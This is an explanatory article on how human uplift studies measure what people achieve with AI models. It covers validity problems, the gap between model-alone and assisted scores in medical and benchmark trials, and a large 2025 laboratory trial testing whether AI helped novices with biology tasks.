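# Measurement problems when an AI capability evaluation includes human participants

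## What is measured when people take part in an AI evaluation?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In most evaluations, the system works alone. The usual form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. A program gives each question to the model, compares the reply with an answer key, and reports the percentage correct. That percentage is a model-alone score, because no person helped the model or used its replies.

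Human uplift studies measure how access to an AI system changes human performance on a task (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). Researchers recruit people, give some of them access to the model, set everyone the same task and mark their work. The result is the difference in marks between those who had the model and those who did not. These studies are usually randomised controlled trials (RCTs), the kind of experiment used to test new drugs.

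The gap is called the uplift, a word that suggests improvement, although uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because people in some of these studies did no better with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad sense of uplift, meaning any gain in human performance from access to AI, with the narrower sense used by the UK government's AI Security Institute, meaning the help that a bad actor could get.

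### How the experiment works

If office workers who use AI do better work than colleagues who don't, the AI may not be the reason. People who take up a new tool early are often more skilled or more motivated, and might have done better anyway. Random assignment addresses this problem by having a computer randomly decide which participants get the model. Chance then determines how differences in skill and motivation are spread between the two groups, along with any differences that nobody thought to measure. If the gap in results is larger than chance would readily produce, the model is the most likely explanation.

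In statistical terms, each participant has two potential outcomes, the score *Y*₁ they would get on the task with the model and the score *Y*₀ they would get without it. The effect of the model on that person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Nobody can observe both scores, because a person who has done the task with the model cannot then do it fresh without it. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect for the group, though not the effect for each individual, because the average score of those without the model estimates what the others would have scored without it.

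The substitution assumes that access to the model means the same thing for everyone who has it, and that one participant's access doesn't change another's score. Paskov and colleagues argue that AI makes both assumptions harder to meet. A company may update its model halfway through a study without telling anyone, so that early and late participants use different systems. Participants in the same class or office talk to each other, so a good strategy that one of them got from the model can reach people who were supposed to work without it.

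The control group consists of participants who work without the AI system under test, though seldom without any help. They usually have ordinary internet access, as in the laboratory trial with beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), and can even have a second model, as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers also choose an outcome measure, which they record for every participant and then compare. It might be whether the person finished, how many minutes the work took, or the mark an expert gave it without knowing who had used AI.

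An effect is usually stated as a difference or a ratio. In an invented example, 200 volunteers have an hour to repair a faulty spreadsheet, and a randomly chosen half get an AI model. Thirty of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 as a ratio (30 divided by 20). If the spreadsheet were much harder, and only three people succeeded with the model and two without, the ratio would still be 1.5 but the difference would be 1 percentage point. If nobody in the control group succeeded, the ratio would be undefined.

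### Why developers and governments want such studies

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what people could do with it that they cannot do already. A benchmark does not measure this. A model may score very well on virology questions and still add little for a user who could have found the same answers with a search engine. It may also be more useful than its score suggests, because a person can adjust the prompt, correct the model's mistakes and ask follow-up questions, while an automated test uses fixed questions and accepts fixed answers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives this as a reason for testing with people. The US standards agency NIST, which announced a draft guide to benchmark testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, also acknowledges that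 benchmarks, though common and convenient, cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists human uplift studies among its examples of model evaluation, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming (attempts by testers to draw harmful behaviour out of a model). The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so the result of a human uplift study can directly affect whether a model is released.

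Developers also write their own safety policies, with capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds refer to increasing what people can do, which sounds like uplift. But as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, they often don't specify whether those people already have some AI to help them. Researchers have also run the same kind of trial outside misuse, on programming, legal work and customer service, where the hope is that uplift will be large.

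The first text-based studies in biology date from January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the research organisation RAND, had 15 small teams write attack plans, some with a language model and some with the internet only. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable expert judges thought the plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

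### What the score depends on

A participant's expected score, meaning the average over many participants of the same kind in the same conditions, depends on at least seven things:

expected score = *f*(model, person, training, interface, time, comparison tools, task)

Comparison tools are whatever the control group has to work with. In the OpenAI and RAND studies these were the internet, and the other participants had the internet as well as a model. Uplift is then the difference between two values of the function, one with the model and one without, while everything else stays the same:

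uplift = *f*(model, person, …, task) − *f*(no model, person, …, task)

Uplift is the value measured with the model minus the value measured without it (or the first value divided by the second, for a ratio). It still depends on the other six factors. For example, the same model might have a large uplift for a beginner and almost none for an expert, perhaps because the expert already does the task almost perfectly and has little room to improve, and both measurements would be correct.

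Benchmarks avoid most of this, because their designers fix these factors or leave them out.

| Factor | In a benchmark | In a human uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Changes from one run to the next; everything else stays put | One version, provided that its developer does not update it during the study |
| Person | Nobody | Beginners, students, experts or a mixture |
| Training | None; the testers write the prompts | Nothing, a short handout or a course in using the model |
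| Interface | A script | A chat window, perhaps with search or other tools |
| Time | A limit on attempts or on the length of replies | Anything from minutes to months |
| Comparison tools | None; testers compare models with each other | The internet, older software, a human adviser or another model |
| Task | A fixed list of questions | A piece of work that ought to resemble the real one |

Benchmark testers decide how to word the prompts, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, and these choices can change the score substantially. Getting the best performance a model can give is called elicitation. In a benchmark, the testers do this themselves, and they can write their settings into a script and rerun it on later models. In a human uplift study, the participants do much of the elicitation, and each of them asks different questions and gives up at a different point.

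The two 2024 studies used very different settings to test what sounds like the same question. OpenAI tested people individually, in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Mouton and colleagues at RAND tested teams of three on two unnamed models over seven weeks, with each member working up to 80 hours. OpenAI suggested that these differences, along with its larger sample and different marking scheme, might help explain why its reading of the evidence was somewhat less reassuring than RAND's. That is plausible, but the studies differed in nearly every respect, so nobody can tell from the two results which difference mattered.

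For this reason, a statement such as "the model gives an uplift of 1.5" is incomplete. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for a complete statement, with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its margin of error, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. The template ends with a statement of how far the finding generalizes without further evidence. According to the document, a claim that does not fit the template usually goes beyond what the study can support.

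### Three kinds of validity

Researchers who choose values for all these factors can go wrong in several ways, and social scientists have a long-established vocabulary for them.

A construct is what researchers want a test to measure, as distinct from the score it produces. Construct validity is how well a study's tasks, people, tools and measures match the construct. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, in the 2024 studies, the RAND teams produced plans and the OpenAI participants looked up information, but neither exercise tested whether anybody could make a biological threat. OpenAI made the same point about its own results. A higher mark on a written answer is therefore evidence about finding and organising information. Treating it as evidence about the danger itself requires further assumptions about what happens in a laboratory.

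*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a later paper, calls uplift "not well defined" and proposes that researchers derive it from an explicit risk model that describes who the actor is, what they want and what resources they have. Researchers need this model before they can decide which outcome is worth recording. For a lone amateur with little money, the relevant outcome might be getting by with poor equipment.

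Internal validity is the narrower question of whether the AI system caused the difference that the study found. If a third of the control group quietly uses a chatbot on their phones, this contamination makes the two groups more alike, so the researchers will report too small an effect, or none, even if the model helped a great deal. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, in which patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug.

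External validity is the extent to which an effect also holds for other people, settings, models and times. Another interviewee wanted to know how AI affects lawyers' work but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost more than the budget allowed. The result may be sound for law students, but practising lawyers might gain less from AI because they already know more, or gain more because they can spot a bad answer and ask again.

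In the function above, the choice of task and comparison tools mostly affects construct validity, and the choice of people mostly affects external validity. Paskov and colleagues count a change to the model during the study as a threat to both internal validity, because participants did not all get the same thing, and construct validity, because it is no longer clear what "the model" was. Statisticians often add a fourth kind of validity, which concerns whether the numbers are strong enough to support the conclusion.

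Improving one kind of validity tends to weaken another. Researchers who put people in a supervised room for two hours can stop them from using chatbots that aren't part of the study, but few people work that way. Letting participants work at home for a month is closer to real use, but the researchers lose control over which tools each person uses. Strength in one kind of validity also doesn't make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the result of a well-run experiment with a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question".

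### What practitioners have run into

Published results tend to leave out the compromises, so it is hard to judge from them how often these problems arise. Paskov and colleagues therefore interviewed people who run the studies. They searched the literature for human uplift studies, wrote to the researchers and asked each of them whom else to approach. They contacted 53 people and interviewed the 16 who agreed, in July and August 2025.

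The 16 practitioners discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest had nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Six dealt mainly with biology, and the rest covered software, cybersecurity, medicine and other subjects. Seven of the 16 were designed at least partly to test whether a model could help an attacker do serious harm.

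The researchers identified nine recurring difficulties in the transcripts and rated how specific each is to language models. Only one, the model changing while the study is running, got the top rating. Finding suitable participants and designing realistic tasks got the lowest, because any experimenter would recognise these problems and existing methods largely address them. Four fell in between, including the choice of a control condition and differences in how skilfully people use AI. These four have precedents in medicine and economics, but the standard remedies fall short.

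This is good evidence of which problems practitioners meet, but only weak evidence of how much those problems distort results, because nobody measured the distortion. The sample is also skewed. Fourteen of the 16 practitioners worked at institutions in the United States, most had experience of a single study, and only one came from an AI company, although the researchers had tried repeatedly to reach more. Companies run some of the studies that matter most for release decisions, and their methods are the hardest for outsiders to see. Even in this sample, three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and the field has not yet agreed on a reporting standard for those that are.

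## Does the score describe the model, the person or the two together?

An evaluation with human participants involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: the model-alone score, the assisted score (how well people do with the model) and the uplift (the assisted score minus the score of a control group without the model). Any two of these are not enough to calculate the third. For example, the assisted score and the uplift together give the control group's score, but not the model-alone score. The model-alone and assisted scores don't give the uplift, because calculating it requires the control group's score. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right alone. A person who pastes in every question and copies out every reply will also get 60%. Someone who leaves out half the details might get 20%, and someone who can spot the model's mistakes might get 75%. The uplift in each case depends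 on what that person would have scored without the model.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured all of these quantities on the same questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and recruited 650 online workers. Each worker answered some questions unaided and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also put each question to each model 50 times with no person involved.

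Across questions, the model-alone and assisted scores had a correlation of only about 0.45. If people had reproduced the model's accuracy, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even allowing for sampling error. The model-alone score predicted how much people improved even less well, with a correlation of about 0.27. Predictions from a formula that combined the model's accuracy with that of unaided people still had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the assisted score.

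GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people were involved. It was 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points when they tried the question themselves first. On mathematics, people did worse than the model alone when they used GPT-4o, but not when they used Llama. Chang and colleagues attribute this to people lowering the score by leaving things out of their prompts and sometimes raising it by catching the model's errors, of which Llama made more. Newer models make fewer errors for people to catch, so the sizes of these gaps will have changed.

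The model-alone score also depends on how testers prompt the model. When Chang and colleagues required single-letter answers, as many leaderboards do, the model-alone scores differed from the assisted scores by an average of 21 points. When they allowed free-form answers, the average difference was 10 points.

### Why uplift needs a population

The choice of participants can change which model scores higher, as in this invented example. Novices succeed at a task 10% of the time alone, 40% with model A and 20% with model B. Experts succeed 50% of the time alone, 55% with A and 75% with B. Perhaps A's answers explain the basics in detail but contain little that is new to an expert, while B's are terse and technical, and most novices cannot follow them.

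| Who takes part | No model | With A | With B | Uplift of A | Uplift of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Experts only | 50% | 55% | 75% | 5 points | 25 points |
| Half novices, half experts | 30% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 80% novices, 20% experts | 18% | 43% | 31% | 25 points | 13 points |

If a researcher recruits equal numbers of novices and experts, the average uplift is 17.5 points for both models, even though novices gain 30 points from A and 10 from B, while experts gain 5 from A and 25 from B. With four novices for every expert, A appears to help almost twice as much as B. In general, if *p* is the proportion of novices, the average uplift is 5 + 25*p* points for A and 25 − 15*p* points for B, so the models tie only when *p* is one half.

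The models are the same in every row, and every figure is correct. "The uplift of model A" is therefore undefined until someone specifies a population. Model A is the greater concern among amateurs, and model B among trained specialists. An average over a mixed sample doesn't describe the risk from either group, unless the mixture matches the people in question. OpenAI avoided this problem in its 2024 biology study by reporting results for experts and students separately.

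### A trial of medical advice for the public

A randomised trial led from the University of Oxford shows how far the three quantities can differ. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a short description of a medical problem, written as though it were happening to them. They then chose the healthcare service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered in making that choice.

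Three doctors wrote ten such scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from these four doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

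On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right service in 56.3%. People in the three groups with a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in at most 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group and the people with models did not differ significantly in choosing a service. Uplift was therefore negative on the task where the models alone scored higher, and about zero on the other.

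The transcripts show that the models' knowledge was lost at two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those participants added more symptoms later. More knowledge was lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

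The users and the models both contributed to the low assisted scores. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, so doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final one. Knowing what to ask is part of medical skill, and a test that supplies all the facts at the start does not measure it. A low assisted score can therefore reflect a weakness in the model that does not show up in its model-alone score.

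Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

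Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring could not explain why the control group did better, because the same rule applied to everyone. The participants were also paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms, and people who are really ill might try harder or panic.

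The models have since improved a great deal. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the best reasoning models now rival or exceed doctors on difficult diagnostic tasks, although clinicians had tidied up the case descriptions before the tests. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether such gains will reach real users. Their percentages describe 2024 models, but their finding that users may not benefit even when a model can give the right answer does not depend on how good those models were.

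### Does the ability belong to the pair?

If a model names the right condition alone but a person using the model does not, it is not obvious what has the ability to diagnose. One answer from philosophy and cognitive science is that some abilities belong to a person and a tool jointly.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a block on the screen and find out whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, while turning the block in the imagination takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the process on the screen is part of the player's thinking, because everyone would call the same process thinking if it happened in the head.

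Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto looks up the address of a museum, while his counterpart Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They count the notebook's contents as beliefs because Otto consults it constantly, can get at the contents easily and accepts them without question. They doubted that the internet would qualify, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

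*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) makes a related argument about airline cockpits. As an airliner slows down to land, the crew must extend parts of the wing at particular speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. The pilots find the card for that weight and slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places around the edge of the speed dial. They then only need to watch the needle approach each marker. Hutchins points out that speed bugs, though usually described as memory aids, do not improve the pilots' memories. He argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, while the pilots do the easier job of judging whether the needle lines up with a marker. A test of the pilots' memory or an inspection of the markers would therefore be a poor guide to whether the aircraft slows down safely.

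Adams and Aizawa argue that a thing does not become part of a cognitive system just by being connected to it. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve makes a muscle contract, but the nerve is not part of the muscle. On their account, a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and in particular because it involves representations that do not get their meaning from anything else, such as a social convention. Words in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what words mean, so by this standard Otto's notebook contains no thoughts.

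In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a single brain cell does not think either, yet it is part of a system that does. Clark argues that the notebook's connection to a person is meant to settle whether the notebook belongs to such a system, and that nobody claimed the notebook thinks by itself. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) also defends the extended mind against the objection.

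Much of this debate does not need to be resolved for measurement. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant that a person and a tool form a cognitive system, and deny only that every part of such a system does the thinking. They do not object to research on how people work with tools. Both sides can accept the same trial, scores and uplift. Both can also accept that researchers may be unable to infer a system's performance from tests of its parts, a claim that the results of Chang and colleagues and of Bean and colleagues directly support.

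The dispute affects whom a study should recruit and what it should use as a control. If the ability belongs to an established pair, like Otto and the notebook, then a participant who is new to the model is a poor example of it. Researchers would want people who already rely on the model, and would record how often they consult it, how easily they get what they need and how readily they accept its answers. Clark and Chalmers compare taking away the external part of such a system to removing part of the brain. On that view, heavy AI users are impaired when they have to work without AI, so their scores make a misleading baseline. On Adams and Aizawa's view, they are the same people without a tool. The choice of baseline still depends mainly on the decision the study is meant to inform, because someone who wants to know what a new model adds needs to compare it with whatever people would otherwise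 have.

The criteria that make Otto's notebook part of his mind do not guarantee good results, though. Automatically accepting what is in the notebook works for Otto because it is usually right. In the Oxford trial, only about a third of the medical conditions that the models suggested in conversation were correct, so participants who accepted every suggestion would have had mostly wrong answers.

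### Present and potential performance

A trial measures what people achieve with a model at their current level of skill. The same people may achieve much more after years of practice. In the invented example, suppose that novices using B learned over time to follow its technical answers and rose from 20% to 70%, while those using A rose from 40% to 50%. A trial in the first week would rank A above B, even though people would do better with B in the long run.

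In the Oxford trial, a participant who typed in the whole scenario and passed on the model's answer would have scored around 95%, about the same as the model alone. People could learn to do this in minutes. The model-alone score is therefore a rough minimum for what a practised user could achieve on a task that can be handed over completely. This does not hold when the person must do some of the work. Patients at home, for example, have no written scenario to copy and must decide which symptoms to mention. In biology, too, models beat most experts on written tests before novices using them in a laboratory had shown any significant gain on the core tasks as a whole.

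The model-alone score is not a maximum either, because a skilled user can correct the model or give it better tools. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, published an account of that laboratory trial by one of the people who ran it. The account describes such a trial as measuring a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and outside developers may need months to build products that make it more useful. A trial that ends before either happens could underestimate what the model will eventually let people do.

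Safety decisions often need the potential figure because a release has effects long after the trial ends. People who want to cause harm may have more time and motivation to practise than paid volunteers, and they can wait for better tools. Much depends on whether the developer can reverse the decision. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a larger effect. The account published by METR proposes trials about twice a year for this purpose, and accepts that a few months of higher risk might be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. If the company instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), it cannot get them back, so it must judge what people will be able to do with the model for as long as copies exist.

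That judgement is always partly a forecast, since nobody can give participants years of practice with a new model. It is also easy to abuse, because almost any trial result is compatible with an alarming guess about the future. A useful forecast has to specify who is practising, for how long and with what tools, just as a statement about uplift has to specify a population.

Potential uplift is even harder to estimate than a potential assisted score, because uplift is the difference between the assisted and unassisted scores, and both can change. Paskov and colleagues list changes in users' skill and shifting baselines among the threats to external validity. After several years, people will be better at using the model, but those without it may have other models that are just as good, so the assisted score could rise while the uplift falls.

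## What did the largest laboratory trial with novices find?

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, spent the summer of 2025 testing whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. It recruited 153 novices around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial was larger and longer than any earlier one of its kind, and it cost $1.9 million, according to the account METR published.

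The trial excluded people with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet only. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. The control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post on them.

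The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

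Everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to work with or without it, so the two groups differed in their access to AI but not in their training.

The assessors did not know whose work they were marking. Two couriers, who had no part in the marking or the analysis, collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. The researchers also wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group. This mattered because they changed some of the rules along the way. For example, after the study ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They did not yet know which results belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

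Participants knew whether they had AI, which no trial of this sort can avoid. Contamination seems to have been low. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group, and only four of its 76 members reported using one during the study, though seven gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

### Three readings of the same data

The main outcome, which the researchers had named in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three. In a survey for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, forecasters and biology experts had predicted a clear advantage for the AI group.

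| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

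The interval in the top row runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to more than doubling it. With only nine successes in total, chance has a large effect on the ratio. If two more people with AI had finished, it would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The trial could not detect a moderate effect in either direction, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence that the effect is zero.

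The main outcome also depended on a few unusually able people. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the control group would have completed all three (69% × 16% × 18%, and 55% × 18% × 12%). The actual rates were several times higher, partly because nobody could start virus production without living cells from the cell culture task, and probably also because some people were good at everything. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture. The chance assignment of a few such people to one group or the other could decide which group did better.

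Results on single tasks were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap, 13.6 percentage points, on cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% with AI and 63% without succeeded, and that difference was significant. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one borderline result is not very surprising.

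The results for partial progress favour AI even more consistently. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of molecular cloning. These results are not independent, because anyone who finishes a task has passed all its earlier steps, so an early lead tends to persist. A statistical model of how far each person got gives a better summary. It estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

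Even measures of partial progress depend on how researchers define the milestones. In this trial, they registered one intermediate milestone per task in advance, and the two groups passed the one for virus production at nearly the same rate (13.0% with AI, 13.2% without). In the AI group, more people passed the final test for that task than passed the milestone meant to precede it, because the two used different measurements.

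The researchers also combined all five tasks into a single estimate using a Bayesian hierarchical model, which accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill and uses the results from each task to refine the estimates for the others. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

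The same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, where the raw ratio was 0.79 for the same participants and outcome. The estimate rose above 1 because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so a good result in cell culture counts as some evidence about virus production. That assumption is reasonable if AI helps in a general way, by explaining methods and answering questions, but less reasonable if AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, because the average may then describe none of them. The researchers also chose this analysis after the study, once low completion rates had weakened the tests they had planned.

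So the data support "AI made no detectable difference", "AI probably helped a little" and "AI helped people get further at nearly every stage". The main outcome is the strongest candidate for the headline, because the researchers committed to it beforehand and because making a virus requires every core task to work. But it measures only what one person can do alone by a deadline. Someone who could continue after eight weeks would benefit from having got further, and members of a team could each specialise in one task. The trial did not set out to measure either case.

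### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. That figure may be too high, because Anthropic's data did not include files and the researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models.

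Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better. The researchers checked this only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship remains possible. Uploading more images made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

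These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the trial itself, because nobody randomly assigned people to use AI heavily or lightly. Participants whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, and if they do ask more questions, heavy use could appear not to help even when every answer does.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users probably weren't disappointed just because they found the work harder.

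The transcripts suggest that the quality of the help depended on the task. In cell culture, participants got usable step-by-step instructions. In molecular cloning, they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models often got these wrong.

### Hands-on skill or wrong advice?

Many biologists expected novices to find laboratory work hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot easily write down. Better models would not help much if a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle, but the next generation of models might remove the obstacle if it was wrong advice.

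The trial's records for molecular cloning seemed to support the first view. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for materials, and the records listed 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56. It looked as though nearly everyone who asked for materials had chosen the right ones, and most had then failed in the laboratory.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the "correct" requests included both right and wrong pieces of DNA, so making such a request did not mean that a participant knew which pieces to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up what each participant had used in their last attempt.

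Twenty-seven people used the wrong pieces of DNA. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on step.

| Where the 77 people in the AI group ended up | Original records | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong materials or wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Right choices, but no success | 44 | 17 |
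| Success | 12 | 12 |

The recoding changed the apparent reason for failure without changing any participant's result. In the original records, failures after a correct choice outnumbered wrong choices by eleven to one. After the recoding, wrong choices were almost twice as common as failures after a correct choice. The success rate at the hands-on step rose from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%).

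Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the 31 people who chose wrongly would have done at the bench with the right materials. Applying the 41% to all 60 people who asked for materials assumes that those 31 were as capable as the 29 who chose correctly. They may well have been less capable, since someone who can work out which materials to use is probably also more careful in the laboratory. If all 31 had failed even with the right materials, the rate for the 60 would be 20%. If they had succeeded half as often as the 29, it would be about 31%.

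Looking only at the last attempt could also push the figure up. Suppose someone chose correctly, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the materials and switched to others. The recoding would count that person as having chosen wrongly, although the original problem was hands-on skill. The recoding could also push the figure down, because someone who found the right combination in the final week but ran out of time would count as a hands-on failure.

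A participant may make a wrong choice because the model gave bad advice, because the participant left out information the model needed, or because the participant ignored a good answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent bad advice in the transcripts. They also found that the 2025 models responded poorly to badly written prompts, a failure to which both the model and the user contribute.

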